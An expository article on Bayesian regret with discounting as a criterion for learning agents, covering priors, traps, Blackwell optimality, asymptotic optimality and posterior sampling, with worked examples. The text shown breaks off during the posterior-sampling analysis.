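# Bayesian regret with discounting as a success criterion for learning agents

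## Regret, priors and discounting

Bayesian regret measures how much reward a learning agent loses because it does not initially know which environment it is in. It is the difference between the reward the agent could have collected with full knowledge of the environment and the reward it does collect, averaged over a prior, which is a probability distribution over the environments the agent might be in. Discounting determines how much rewards at different times count toward the total. A discount factor close to one gives weight to rewards far in the future, and a common criterion of successful learning is that Bayesian regret goes to zero as the discount factor approaches one. An agent that meets this criterion still loses some reward through its ignorance, but the loss is negligible when the discount factor is close enough to one.

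The criterion comes from reinforcement learning theory, which studies agents that act, receive rewards and use what they observe to act better. Most difficulties with the criterion involve permanent mistakes. If one wrong action can spoil everything that follows, the agent can't make up the loss even with more time.

### Environments, policies and rewards

An agent and its environment interact in steps n = 0, 1, 2, .... At each step the agent takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The history is the record of all actions, observations and rewards so far. An environment is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible next observation and reward, given the history and the agent's action. A policy is a rule that uses the history to pick the agent's next action, possibly at random.

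The tutorial *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* (2025) illustrates these terms with a bird that can step on one of three levers. Lever 1 releases seeds with probability 0.9, Lever 2 with probability 0.5 and Lever 3 with probability 0.3. Seeds give a reward of 1, and no seeds a reward of 0. The tutorial uses losses, defined as one minus the reward, but the regret is the same either way. One policy is to toss a coin between Levers 1 and 2 at the first step, and later to favour whichever lever has the best record. A policy and an environment together fix the probability of every history. For this bird, the probability that the first step is "Lever 1, no seeds" is 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. Multiplying by the probability of each later action and outcome, given the history so far, gives the probability of a longer history.

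Many theorems concern a narrower kind of environment, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a starting state, a set of actions, a reward for each state, and transition probabilities T(t | s, a), the probability of moving to state t after taking action a in state s. These probabilities do not depend on how the agent reached s. Suppose that each lever always releases seeds, except that the lever the bird used last releases them with probability 0.5. An MDP can describe this dependence on the past if its state records the last lever used and whether seeds fell.

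Every environment with finitely many actions and observations becomes an MDP if we treat the whole history as the state. But the set of states is then infinite and no state occurs twice, so the agent cannot learn about a state by returning to it. A theorem about MDPs with a few states therefore assumes a lot about the environment.

### Discount factor, effective horizon and value

The discount factor γ is a number below one, and a reward n steps ahead has weight γⁿ. With γ = 0.9, the first reward has weight 1, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and the fiftieth about 0.006. The weights add up to 1/(1−γ), which is the effective horizon. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999.

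The horizon is gradual. At γ = 0.99, the first 100 steps carry about 63% of the total weight, and later steps carry the rest. The discount factor γ can also be interpreted as the probability that an agent survives each step. The agent then reaches step n with probability γⁿ and lives for 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

The normalised value of a policy π in an environment μ is

V(π, μ, γ) = (1−γ) · E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …],

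where rₙ is the reward at step n and E stands for the expected value over the histories that π and μ produce. The factor 1−γ keeps the result between 0 and 1 for every γ. A bird that always steps on Lever 1 has value 0.9, however patient it is. In the variant where a lever pays less well twice running, a bird that never changes levers gets 1 at the first step and 0.5 on average after that. This is worth 0.55 at γ = 0.9 and 0.505 at γ = 0.99, while a bird that keeps switching gets 1.

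Without discounting, the sum of rewards over an endless future can be infinite, and comparing two infinite sums doesn't show which policy is better. The discount factor γ also sets how far-sighted the agent is, which can change which policy is best. Suppose a machine gives a reward of 0.5 at every step, but can be upgraded at any time. The upgrade gives no reward for three steps and a reward of 1 at every step after that. Scaled by 1 − γ, the total discounted reward is 0.5 for never upgrading and γ³ for upgrading at once, so upgrading is better only if γ is above about 0.79. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) uses the known result that in an MDP with finitely many states and actions, the set of optimal actions in each state stays the same for all γ between some threshold and 1. These actions are called Blackwell optimal.

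### Regret in a single environment

Write V*(μ, γ) for the best value that any policy achieves in the environment μ. The regret of a policy is its shortfall from that value:

Reg(π, μ, γ) = V*(μ, γ) − V(π, μ, γ).

When there are finitely many actions and observations, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Discounting gives the distant future little weight, so two policies that agree for the first N steps differ in value by at most γᴺ, which is about 0.005 for γ = 0.9 and N = 50. Value is therefore a continuous function of the policy. The set of all policies is compact, which roughly means that any sequence of better and better policies gets arbitrarily close to some policy in the set, and a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum.

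Suppose the bird wastes its first 20 steps on Lever 2 and then moves to Lever 1 for good. It loses 0.4 on each of those steps, so its regret is 0.4 × (1−γ²⁰), which is 0.35 at γ = 0.9, 0.073 at γ = 0.99 and 0.008 at γ = 0.999. The regret shrinks because the same 20 steps make up less of the total discounted weight as γ rises. A bird that stays on Lever 2 forever has regret 0.4 at every γ. Taking the limit γ → 1 therefore separates a delay in learning from a failure to learn, without requiring a decision in advance about how long learning may take.

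Regret compares the best policy's return with the agent's, counting both from the first step. The best policy starts in the same state as the agent but follows its own trajectory, so its return is unaffected by the agent's early mistakes, and the losses from those mistakes count toward the agent's regret.

Some works leave out the factor 1−γ, or add up undiscounted rewards over a fixed number of steps T. Regret is then a total, and success means that this total grows more slowly than the horizon (sublinear regret). Kosoy's 2019 paper gives the same bound both as a total of order (1−γ)^(−3/4) and as a normalised regret of order (1−γ)^(1/4). Ignoring constants, the bound at γ = 0.9999 is a loss of 1,000 steps' worth of reward over an effective horizon of 10,000 steps, or a normalised regret of 0.1.

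### Averaging over a prior

So far we have taken the environment as given, but a learning agent does not know which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent represents this uncertainty by a prior w, where w(μ) is the probability it assigns to the environment being μ. From here on, the prior covers a finite or countable list of environments.

The prior w can be turned into a single environment, the Bayes mixture ξ, in which chance picks an environment according to w and the agent acts without knowing which one. The mixture's prediction of the next observation is the average of the environments' predictions, each weighted by that environment's current probability, which Bayes' rule updates after every step. For example, a lever might release seeds with probability 0.9 or 0.3, with each hypothesis having prior probability 0.5. The mixture's probability of seeds at the first step is then 0.6. If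 seeds fall, the probability of the more generous hypothesis rises to 0.45/0.6 = 0.75, and the probability of seeds at the next step is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.75. The mixture's predictions depend on the past even though neither hypothesis's predictions do, because past observations carry information about which hypothesis is true. For this reason, a mixture of small MDPs is usually not a small MDP, and finding the best policy for it can be much harder than finding the best policy for each MDP in it.

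The Bayes-optimal policy is the policy with the highest value averaged over the prior, or equivalently the best policy in the mixture. Like the optimal policy for a single environment it depends on γ, so one usually speaks of a family of policies, one for each γ. Bayesian regret is regret averaged over the prior:

BR(π, w, γ) = Σ w(μ) · Reg(π, μ, γ).

Minimising this quantity turns out to be the same as maximising prior-averaged value. To see why, put in the definition of regret and split the sum in two:

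BR(π, w, γ) = Σ w(μ) · V*(μ, γ) − Σ w(μ) · V(π, μ, γ).

The first sum depends on the prior and on γ, but not on the policy. The second sum is the prior-weighted average of the policy's values in the separate environments. Hutter (2002) states in *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* that this average equals the policy's value in the mixture ξ. At any fixed γ, a policy therefore has lower Bayesian regret exactly when it has higher prior-averaged value, and the Bayes-optimal policy has the least Bayesian regret. Changing an agent's objective from maximising expected reward under its prior to minimising Bayesian regret would not change its actions.

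The change of wording does add a benchmark, the average value of an agent that knows the environment from the outset, which is given by the first sum. Without it, a prior-averaged value of 0.6 could be excellent or poor, depending on how much value was attainable. The least possible Bayesian regret is therefore the average value the Bayes-optimal agent would gain if it were told the true environment before its first step. Hutter proves that this amount is never negative, because the best value in the mixture is at most the average of the best values in its component environments.

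A prior is learnable if some family of policies has Bayesian regret that goes to zero as γ approaches one. This means that when γ is close to one, the agent can learn the information it lacks relative to the benchmark while losing little reward.

### Two buttons

An agent faces two buttons, A and B. One leads to reward 1 at every step forever, the other to reward 0, and the first press is final. The agent assigns probability 0.4 to the environment in which A is the good button and 0.6 to the one in which B is. It can't find out which is good without pressing one.

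In either environment the best value is 1, since a constant reward of 1 has normalised value 1 at every γ. Let the agent press A with probability q. If A is the good button, it goes wrong with probability 1−q and its regret is 1−q. If B is the good button, its regret is q. Its Bayesian regret is

0.4(1−q) + 0.6q = 0.4 + 0.2q.

The minimum Bayesian regret is 0.4, at q = 0, where the agent always presses B. The calculation doesn't depend on γ, so Bayesian regret stays at 0.4 or above however far-sighted the agent becomes. Bayesian regret here also equals the agent's chance of ruin, because regret is 1 when the agent presses the wrong button and 0 otherwise.

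In this example, the agent needs only one press to learn with certainty, from the reward, which environment it is in. By then it is too late to use that knowledge. A criterion that judged the agent by how accurate its beliefs become would still give it the highest possible score.

Suppose instead that the agent chooses a button at every step, and that the good button gives a reward of 1 each time and the bad one gives 0. The Bayes-optimal agent presses B first and switches if it gets nothing. It misses the first step's reward with probability 0.4, and that step has weight 1−γ, so its Bayesian regret is 0.4(1−γ).

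| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon | Least Bayesian regret, free choice at each step | Least Bayesian regret, first press final |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.04 | 0.4 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.0004 | 0.4 |

The two versions have the same credences and the same best first move. They differ only in whether a wrong press loses the reward from one step or from all of them. In the second case, the wrong press leads to a trap, a state whose entry reduces normalised value by an amount that does not shrink to zero as γ approaches one.

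An alternative that needs no prior is to judge the agent by the worse of its two regrets, 1−q and q. This worst-case regret is smallest at q = 0.5, where the agent tosses a fair coin and has regret 0.5 whichever button is good. The coin toss also has a Bayesian regret of 0.5, which is worse than the 0.4 from always pressing B. Always pressing B gives regret 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, but its average is lower because the environment with regret 1 is the less probable one. If the credences were even, every q would give a Bayesian regret of 0.5, and the two measures would agree on the best attainable score. More generally, Russo and Van Roy (2013) point out in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* that Bayesian and worst-case regret can differ much only if regret varies a good deal between environments.

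The match between Bayesian regret and the chance of ruin also depends on how one describes the problem. Suppose there is a single environment, in which a biased coin decides after the press which button was the good one, A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. Every policy has the same value as before, and an agent that presses B still ends up with nothing in 40% of cases. But no policy in this environment has a value above 0.6, so the agent's regret is zero. Regret counts only losses that the agent could have avoided by knowing the environment, and that knowledge includes the coin's odds but not how it will land.

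### Where the notions come from

The two-button example goes back to Hutter (2000), *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*. Hutter was looking for a universal policy, one whose total reward over a long lifetime would come close to the best possible in every environment, and used a pair of environments to show that none exists. In both, one first output leads to "heaven", with reward 1 in all later cycles, and the other leads to "hell", with reward 0, but the outputs are swapped between the two environments. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, Hutter's 2007 restatement of the theory, draws the pair as two small deterministic MDPs. The argument there concerns a policy that picks one output outright, but the coin toss above shows that a policy that randomises still has regret of at least 0.5 in one of the two environments.

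Bayesian regret has a separate history in the study of bandit problems, where an agent chooses repeatedly among actions with unknown average rewards, as with the levers or the buttons that allow a fresh choice at each step. Russo and Van Roy define it as the expected value of regret under the prior, also called Bayes risk or expected regret. They add up the shortfall over T periods without discounting. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, dividing this total by T gives a figure in the same range. They average over the prior partly because most of their results then hold for any prior over a given class of reward functions, whereas earlier analyses of the same algorithm had each fixed one convenient prior. In their setting, taking an action does not worsen the agent's future prospects, so the problem of the final press does not arise.

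Kosoy combined the two lines of work. Kosoy's 2017 paper *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers families of policies with one policy for each time scale of discounting. It examines whether the shortfall from the best value vanishes as the time scale grows, in environments of any kind, and relates the answer to Bayes-optimal policies. The 2019 paper restates the criterion for MDPs with normalised regret and bounds the average regret over a finite number of equally probable hypotheses. It opens with a version of the two buttons in which one action keeps the agent in a state with reward 1, the other moves it permanently to a state with reward 0, and the agent does not know which is which.

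Kosoy has also made a much stronger claim for the criterion, in a comment on the essay *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*: any reasonable reinforcement learning algorithm, including deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by reward, must have Bayesian regret that vanishes in the limit relative to some natural prior. Kosoy concedes that nobody has yet described such a prior for deep learning. The claim also depends heavily on what counts as "natural", because a prior that puts all its weight on one environment is learnable by the policy that is optimal in that environment.

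Two decades later, the problem in Hutter's example still limits what a learning guarantee can cover. An action the agent has never tried might lead to paradise or to disaster, so both ignoring it and trying it could be serious mistakes. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim et al., 2025) calls this the "Heaven or Hell" problem and sorts earlier work by the assumption each approach makes to get around it.

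## Traps, and which kinds of regret count them

As the discount factor γ approaches one, the loss from a mistake depends increasingly on how long its effects last, which is why the bird that wasted 20 steps on Lever 2 differs from the bird that stayed there forever. An agent that earns nothing for its first k steps, and is then as well placed as it could have been, loses at most 1−γᵏ of normalised value. For 100 steps, this bound is 0.095 at γ = 0.999 and 0.0001 at γ = 0.999999. A permanent cut in reward, however, reduces normalised value by the same amount at every γ.

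Whether a loss still counts as γ approaches 1 does not depend on its severity. A scratch that lowers every later reward by 0.01 adds 0.01 to regret at any γ. At γ = 0.999, a delay of 100 steps adds far more, 0.095, but that amount shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, while the scratch still adds 0.01.

### Traps in a finite Markov decision process

Kosoy gives a formal version for MDPs with finitely many states and actions. Let V(s, γ) be the best normalised value that any policy can obtain from state s, and let Q(s, a, γ) be the best value still obtainable after taking action a in s. The two are related by

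Q(s, a, γ) = (1−γ) · R + γ · E[V(t, γ)],

where R is the reward at the current step, t is the next state and E averages over the possible next states. Write V⁰(s) and Q⁰(s, a) for the limits of these quantities as γ approaches one. The current reward has weight 1−γ, so it drops out of the limit and leaves Q⁰(s, a) = E[V⁰(t)]. An action is then worth exactly what the next state is worth on average.

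Kosoy writes A⁰(s) for the set of actions with the highest Q⁰ in state s, and describes them as the actions that don't enter traps. Taking any other action loses V⁰(s) − Q⁰(s, a), and increasing γ doesn't recover this loss. A⁰(s) is never empty, because the best action in s has Q⁰(s, a) = V⁰(s).

The machine from the previous section yields a reward of 0.5 per step, or 1 per step after an upgrade that takes three steps without reward. This example adds a third option, overloading the machine, which yields a reward of 1 once and destroys it. The table shows Q for each action, assuming the agent acts optimally afterwards.

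| Action now | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.999 | Limit Q⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upgrade | 0.729 | 0.970 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Wait one step, then upgrade | 0.706 | 0.966 | 0.997 | 1 |
| Overload | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0 |

Only overloading enters a trap. The upgrade is just as irreversible, but it leads to a state with the best possible prospects, so irreversibility alone does not make a trap.

Waiting is also in A⁰, because a single wait loses almost nothing when γ is close to one. But avoiding traps is not enough to make regret vanish. An agent that waits at every step never enters a trap, but it earns 0.5 forever and its regret approaches 0.5. Kosoy makes the same point about bandits, where every action is safe in this sense, but an agent that chooses at random has regret that does not shrink unless all the actions have the same expected reward.

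The definition also covers risky actions. Suppose that a mild overload destroys the machine with probability 0.01 and otherwise does no harm. Its Q⁰ is 0.99, against 1 for waiting, so it falls outside A⁰. One mild overload reduces long-run value by 0.01, but an agent that repeats it at every step will almost certainly destroy the machine eventually, and loses everything in the limit.

### Average reward and Blackwell optimality

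The limit value V⁰ also has a meaning without discounting. The gain of a policy is the average reward per step that it collects in the long run, and its bias is, roughly, the total by which its early rewards exceed or fall short of that average. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) recalls that these two numbers are the leading terms in an expansion of the discounted sum of rewards. For a policy that picks its action from the current state alone,

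E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …] = gain/(1−γ) + bias + terms that vanish as γ → 1.

Multiplying by 1−γ turns the left side into normalised value and the right side into the gain plus (1−γ) times the bias, plus smaller terms. Normalised value therefore tends to the gain as γ approaches 1, and V⁰(s) is the highest long-run average reward obtainable from s.

For the machine, upgrading at once gives a discounted sum close to 1/(1−γ) − 3, because the agent misses three rewards. Waiting one step first gives about 1/(1−γ) − 3.5. The long-run average is 1 in both cases, and the difference of half a reward adds only 0.5(1−γ) to regret.

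*Faster Fixed-Point Methods for Multichain MDPs* (2025) treats the optimal gain as a list with one entry for each state, since in general the best average depends on where the agent starts. An action enters a trap when the next state's entry is, on average, lower than the current state's. In a communicating MDP, where the agent can get from any state to any other, *Asymptotically optimal regret in communicating Markov decision processes* (2025) notes that the optimal gain does not depend on the starting state. All the entries are then equal, so there are no traps. An MDP can also be free of traps without being communicating. The machine without the overload option is an example. Its upgrade can't be reversed, but the best average is 1 both before and after it.

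A policy is called Blackwell optimal if it always takes Blackwell-optimal actions, which are those that stay optimal at every γ above some threshold. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) traces the notion to a 1962 paper by Blackwell, and notes that such a policy exists in every finite MDP and has the highest possible average reward. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) outlines the traditional proof, which starts from the fact that if a policy depends only on the current state, its value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two such values is also a ratio of polynomials, so it is either zero everywhere or changes sign finitely many times. A finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies of this kind, so their ranking stays the same once γ is above the last sign change. Similarly, the limits V⁰ and Q⁰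 exist because a ratio of polynomials that stays between 0 and 1 must converge as γ approaches 1.

The threshold can be very close to one. If the machine's upgrade takes k unpaid steps instead of three, upgrading beats keeping the old machine only when γᵏ exceeds 0.5, so γ must be above 0.993 for k = 100 and above 0.99993 for k = 10,000. Each finite MDP has a threshold, but no single threshold works for all of them.

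Blackwell optimality is a stricter standard than vanishing regret. *Towards Blackwell Optimality* (2025) describes the Blackwell-optimal policies as those with the best gain, then the best bias among these, and so on through infinitely many finer comparisons. For a policy that depends only on the current state, regret goes to zero whenever its gain from the starting state is the best possible, so an agent can waste 20 million steps and still have vanishing regret.

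### Unavoidable ruin and slow recovery

Suppose the machine will eventually fail permanently whatever the agent does. Then the long-run average reward is 0 from every state under every policy, so all actions have the same Q⁰ and none of them enters a trap.

How the agent behaves before the failure may still matter a great deal. Suppose the machine gives a reward of 1 at each step until it fails, and the probability of failure per step is 0.001 with careful use and 0.01 with careless use. With careful use, the machine lasts ten times as long on average. At γ = 0.99, careful use is worth 0.91 and careless use 0.50, so carelessness has a regret of 0.41. At γ = 0.99999, the values are 0.0099 and 0.0010, and the regret is only about 0.009. As γ approaches 1, both values and the regret go to zero. Regret in this case should be evaluated at a fixed γ, because the limit reflects only the time after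 the machine has failed, which happens under every policy.

Mistakes that the agent can undo only slowly raise the opposite difficulty. If recovery takes 10,000 steps without reward, the loss is 0.99995 at γ = 0.999, which is practically the same as never recovering. At γ = 0.999999, the loss is 0.01. Under the formal definition, this mistake is not a trap, but an agent with an effective horizon of 1,000 steps has no reason to treat it differently from one.

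Kosoy estimates the largest loss from such a non-fatal error using t(γ), the steepest slope in θ of the best value V(s, θ) over all states s and all θ between γ and 1. The normalised loss is at most about (1−γ) · t(γ). In the example above, the best value from the state after the mistake is γ¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, whose slope never exceeds 10,000, so the estimated loss is at most 10,000(1−γ). This bound is 0.01 at γ = 0.999999. At γ = 0.999 it is 10, which is uninformative because no loss can exceed 1.

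In a single finite MDP, (1−γ) · t(γ) goes to zero, but across a list of environments it may not. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an introduction to learning theory, considers hypotheses under which an action has consequences for a fixed number of turns.

According to the introduction, such an action is not a trap because the loss becomes negligible as γ approaches one. But if the list contains one environment for every possible duration, at any given γ the loss is still close to 1 in some of them. So regret can go to zero in each environment even though no single γ makes it small in all of them.

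### Three ways to score an early ruin

Whether a trap counts against an agent depends on where the comparison starts. In an environment from Kosoy's 2019 paper, one action keeps the reward at 1 and the other permanently moves the agent to a state with reward 0. Suppose the agent earns 1 at each step from 0 to 9 and is in the zero-reward state from step 10 on.

Regret from the first step compares this agent with one that never makes the mistake. The best value is 1 and the agent's value is 1−γ¹⁰, so its regret is γ¹⁰. This is 0.90 at γ = 0.99 and 0.99 at γ = 0.999, and it approaches 1 as γ approaches 1.

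In one version of episodic learning, which Kosoy describes, regret in each episode compares the agent with a policy that acts as the agent did in all earlier episodes and optimally in the current one. With episodes of 100 steps, the agent loses 90 rewards in the first episode. Both the agent and the comparison policy start the second episode in the bad state. Neither can get any reward from then on, so the agent's regret is zero in this and every later episode. Its average regret per step is 0.9 after one episode, 0.009 after 100 episodes, and zero in the limit.

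In another version of episodic learning, the environment returns to its starting state after every episode, so the ruin really is temporary and the agent can use what it learned from it. This fairly describes training in a simulator. Kosoy objects that it does not fit tasks such as surgery or controlling a spacecraft if the simulator leaves out important details that the agent has to learn while doing the real task.

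Asymptotic optimality keeps γ fixed and lets time go to infinity. At each step it compares the value of the agent's policy from that point on with the best value achievable from there. No policy can do better in the bad state, so for the agent in the example the difference is zero from step 10 onwards, and the agent counts as optimal.

A second agent shows that the measures can also disagree in the other direction. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) describes a bandit with one lever that always gives reward 1 and another that always gives reward 0. The agent pulls the bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good lever at all other steps.

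| Measure | Ruined from step 10 | Bad lever at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, … |
|---|---|---|
| Regret from the first step, γ = 0.999 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Regret from the first step, γ → 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Average episodic regret, over more and more episodes | 0 | 0 |
| Shortfall from the current point, γ fixed, time → ∞ | 0 | at least 1−γ, infinitely often |

The second agent makes mistakes forever, but so rarely that they add up to very little. Only regret counted from the first step ranks the two agents as most people would.

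### Optimality as time goes to infinity

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, distinguish two versions of asymptotic optimality. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class of environments if its shortfall from the current point goes to zero in every environment in the class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if its average shortfall over time goes to zero, which permits infinitely many bad mistakes as long as the share of steps they take up goes to zero. The agent with the bad lever is weakly but not strongly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that under both versions an agent can enter an inescapable "hell" state and count as optimal once it is there. They think this seems unavoidable for learning in environments where some mistakes are permanent.

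Even so, the standard is hard to meet. Lattimore and Hutter prove that, for any computable way of discounting, no deterministic policy is strongly asymptotically optimal in every deterministic environment that a computer program could generate. Their proof uses an environment in which "up" always gives a reward of 0.5 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal policy must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. In a second environment, which looks the same to this agent, a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 at every later "down". The agent never finds out, and its shortfall stays at 0.25 or more. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) later showed that an agent with a bounded horizon can meet the strong standard in all computable environments if it is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more.

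This kind of exploration is dangerous where traps exist. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, study agents that are strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, assuming that the agent's value in the true environment never approaches the maximum of 1. They prove that, with probability 1, any given event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. The agent is therefore eventually either destroyed or no longer able to bring about its own destruction. This happens because the agent has to keep trying everything, since any course of action might lead to maximal reward forever if tried once more.

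Cohen and colleagues call asymptotic optimality a much weaker result than sublinear regret, because it only requires the agent to do as well as possible from where it ends up. An agent in a trap can meet that requirement even though its regret is not sublinear. But the agent with the bad lever has sublinear regret without being strongly asymptotically optimal, so neither property implies the other.

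A Bayes-optimal agent may stop exploring, and this is the clearest case in which the limits in time and in γ give different results. In an example by Cohen and colleagues, a safe action always pays 0.5. With probability 0.5, a doubtful action never pays anything. Otherwise it pays 0 before some unknown step and 1 from then on, with later steps less probable. At γ = 0.9 the agent should test the doubtful action early. Testing it at step 0, and returning to the safe action if the test fails, is worth at least 0.5875, against 0.5 for never testing. But after a failed test at step 100, the probability that the doubtful action never pays is 102/103. Another test is then worth at most about 0.46, less than the 0.5 from the safe action, so the agent never tests again. If the doubtful action starts to pay later, the agent keeps earning 0.5 when it could earn 1, so it is not asymptotically optimal.

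Its Bayesian regret nevertheless vanishes as γ approaches one. A simpler agent could test the doubtful action at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on until it yields a reward. If the rewards begin at step i, this agent discovers them before step 2i (or at step 1, if i is 0), and its loss up to then is negligible when γ is close enough to one. If the rewards never begin, the agent loses half a reward at each test, but the tests are rare. Its regret therefore goes to zero in every environment, and so does the average over the prior. For each γ, the Bayes-optimal policy has Bayesian regret at least as low. Each Bayes-optimal policy still stops testing at some point, but those for higher γ stop later.

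The two kinds of limit agree better when the agent can recover from its mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* defines a condition called recoverability by comparing an agent that has acted as badly as possible up to step t with one that has acted optimally. The environment is recoverable if the difference between the best values the two can obtain from then on goes to zero as t grows. In such an environment, and under mild conditions on discounting, an agent whose expected shortfall goes to zero also has sublinear undiscounted regret, counted from the first step.

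With a fixed γ, however, recoverability is a very strong assumption. If recovering from a mistake takes three steps without reward, the loss is 1−γ³ at both step 10 and step 10 million. The agent's horizon never grows, so recovery would have to become faster and faster for the loss to shrink. The paper suggests a discount function whose effective horizon lengthens over time. Letting γ approach one also lengthens the horizon, but from the first step onwards, and the loss from the three steps then goes to zero.

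Kosoy prefers a limit in γ because a limit in time gives up most of the utility. At γ = 0.99, all steps after the first 1,000 carry about 0.004% of the weight, and a guarantee that applies only as time goes to infinity does not constrain the steps that carry the rest. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, sees the same conflict between discounting, which prioritizes the present, and optimality notions that ignore any finite number of steps. Leike would ideally want finite guarantees, such as precise regret bounds, but considers them impossible in general environments without further assumptions. A limit in γ does not by itself provide a finite guarantee, but regret from the first step is defined at each γ, so a proof that it vanishes in the limit can also include a bound on its size at the γ the agent uses.

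### A different policy for each discount factor

The criterion applies to a family of policies, one for each γ. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* calls this non-anytime learnability and notes that no policy in the family has to be optimal in any of the environments. An anytime guarantee would require one policy that works for every γ.

A family of policies is allowed because the right amount of preparation depends on how much future there is to prepare for. Suppose an agent can study for as long as it likes without reward, then work forever for a reward of t/(t+1) per step, where t is the number of steps it studied. It cannot return to studying once it starts work. The value of studying for t steps is γᵗ · t/(t+1). At γ = 0.99, the best choice is 9 or 10 steps, with a value of about 0.82. At γ = 0.9999, it is about 99 steps, with a value of about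 0.98. As γ approaches 1, the best value also approaches 1, and a family of policies that study for longer and longer achieves this limit.

No single policy's regret approaches 0. An agent that always studies for 99 steps earns 0.99 per step afterwards, so its regret approaches 0.01, and an agent that studies forever earns nothing. The example also shows why Kosoy's definition of a trap is for finite MDPs. This one has infinitely many states, because the number of steps studied is part of the state. Before starting work, the agent has a limit value of 1, and starting work after t steps of study always lowers it to t/(t+1). Under the definition, starting work would therefore always mean entering a trap, and an agent that avoided all traps would never earn anything.

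Kosoy's own algorithm, which has access to an advisor, is not anytime either, because whoever sets up the agent has to choose γ beforehand. The agent keeps to one hypothesis for a number of steps before it chooses again, and that number must grow as (1−γ)^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this is 10 steps at an effective horizon of 10,000 and 100 steps at an effective horizon of 100 million.

If the policy can change with γ, regret can go to zero even though every agent in the family ends up in the trap. In the environment with one fatal action, an agent could behave perfectly for 1/(1−γ)² steps and then take that action. At γ = 0.99 the agent is ruined after 10,000 steps, which lowers its normalised value by about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴. As γ approaches one, the number of steps before ruin grows much faster than the horizon, so regret goes to zero. With a single policy used at every γ, regret would not vanish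 this way, because the ruin would come at a fixed step and the horizon would grow past it. If γ stands for the probability of surviving each step, the late ruin is harmless, since the agent will almost certainly not survive long enough to reach it. If γ is only used to keep the sum of rewards finite, the agent will reach step 10,000 and take the fatal action.

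## Posterior sampling and the assumptions behind its bounds

The Bayes-optimal policy meets the criterion whenever any family of policies does. But computing it requires planning for everything the agent might learn later, which Osband and Van Roy consider feasible only for toy problems (*Why is Posterior Sampling Better than Optimism for Reinforcement Learning?*, 2017). Posterior sampling requires less computation and still has provable bounds on its Bayesian regret. Thompson proposed it for bandits in 1933. Strens extended it to MDPs in 2000 under the name Bayesian dynamic programming (Osband and Van Roy, *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, 2016).

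### The algorithm

The agent starts with a prior and repeats four steps:

1. Draw one environment at random, using the current probabilities.
2. Compute the optimal policy for that environment, as if it were certainly the true one.
3. Follow this policy for a while and record what happens.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule and go back to step 1.

Suppose the bird knows that Lever 2 releases seeds with probability 0.5. For Lever 1, it starts with the two equally probable hypotheses from the first section, 0.9 and 0.3. Before every step, it draws one of them according to their current probabilities. If it first draws 0.9, it steps on Lever 1. Seeds then raise the probability of the 0.9 hypothesis to 0.75, and no seeds lower it to 0.125. If it first draws 0.3, it steps on Lever 2 and learns nothing about Lever 1, so the two hypotheses remain equally probable for the next draw. The probability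 of drawing 0.3 ten times in a row at the start is about 0.001, so the bird will almost certainly try Lever 1 within ten steps, although the algorithm has no separate rule for exploring.

### The key lemma

Let M* be the true environment, Mₖ the environment that the agent draws at the k-th redraw, and h the history up to that moment. The lemma states that, for any function f of the environment,

E[f(Mₖ) | h] = E[f(M*) | h].

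To prove it, let w(μ | h) be the posterior probability of the environment μ. In step 1, the agent draws μ with probability w(μ | h). By Bayes' rule, this is also the probability that the true environment is μ, given h, provided that the true environment was drawn from the prior and the agent's actions depend on it only through the history. Both sides of the equation then equal Σ w(μ | h) · f(μ).

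The lemma doesn't mean that the agent usually draws the true environment. After one success on Lever 1, the true environment and the drawn one each have a 0.75 probability of being the generous one, but the probability that they match is only 0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625.

Now let πₖ be the optimal policy for Mₖ, and let V stand for value over the period until the next redraw. The agent's regret over this period splits into two parts:

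V*(M*) − V(πₖ, M*) = [V*(M*) − V*(Mₖ)] + [V(πₖ, Mₖ) − V(πₖ, M*)].

The split works because πₖ is optimal in Mₖ, so V*(Mₖ) equals V(πₖ, Mₖ). By the lemma, with V* as the function f, the first bracket is zero on average. That leaves the second bracket, which doesn't involve the unknown optimal policy. It is an estimation error, the amount by which the value of the agent's policy in the drawn environment exceeds its value in the true one.

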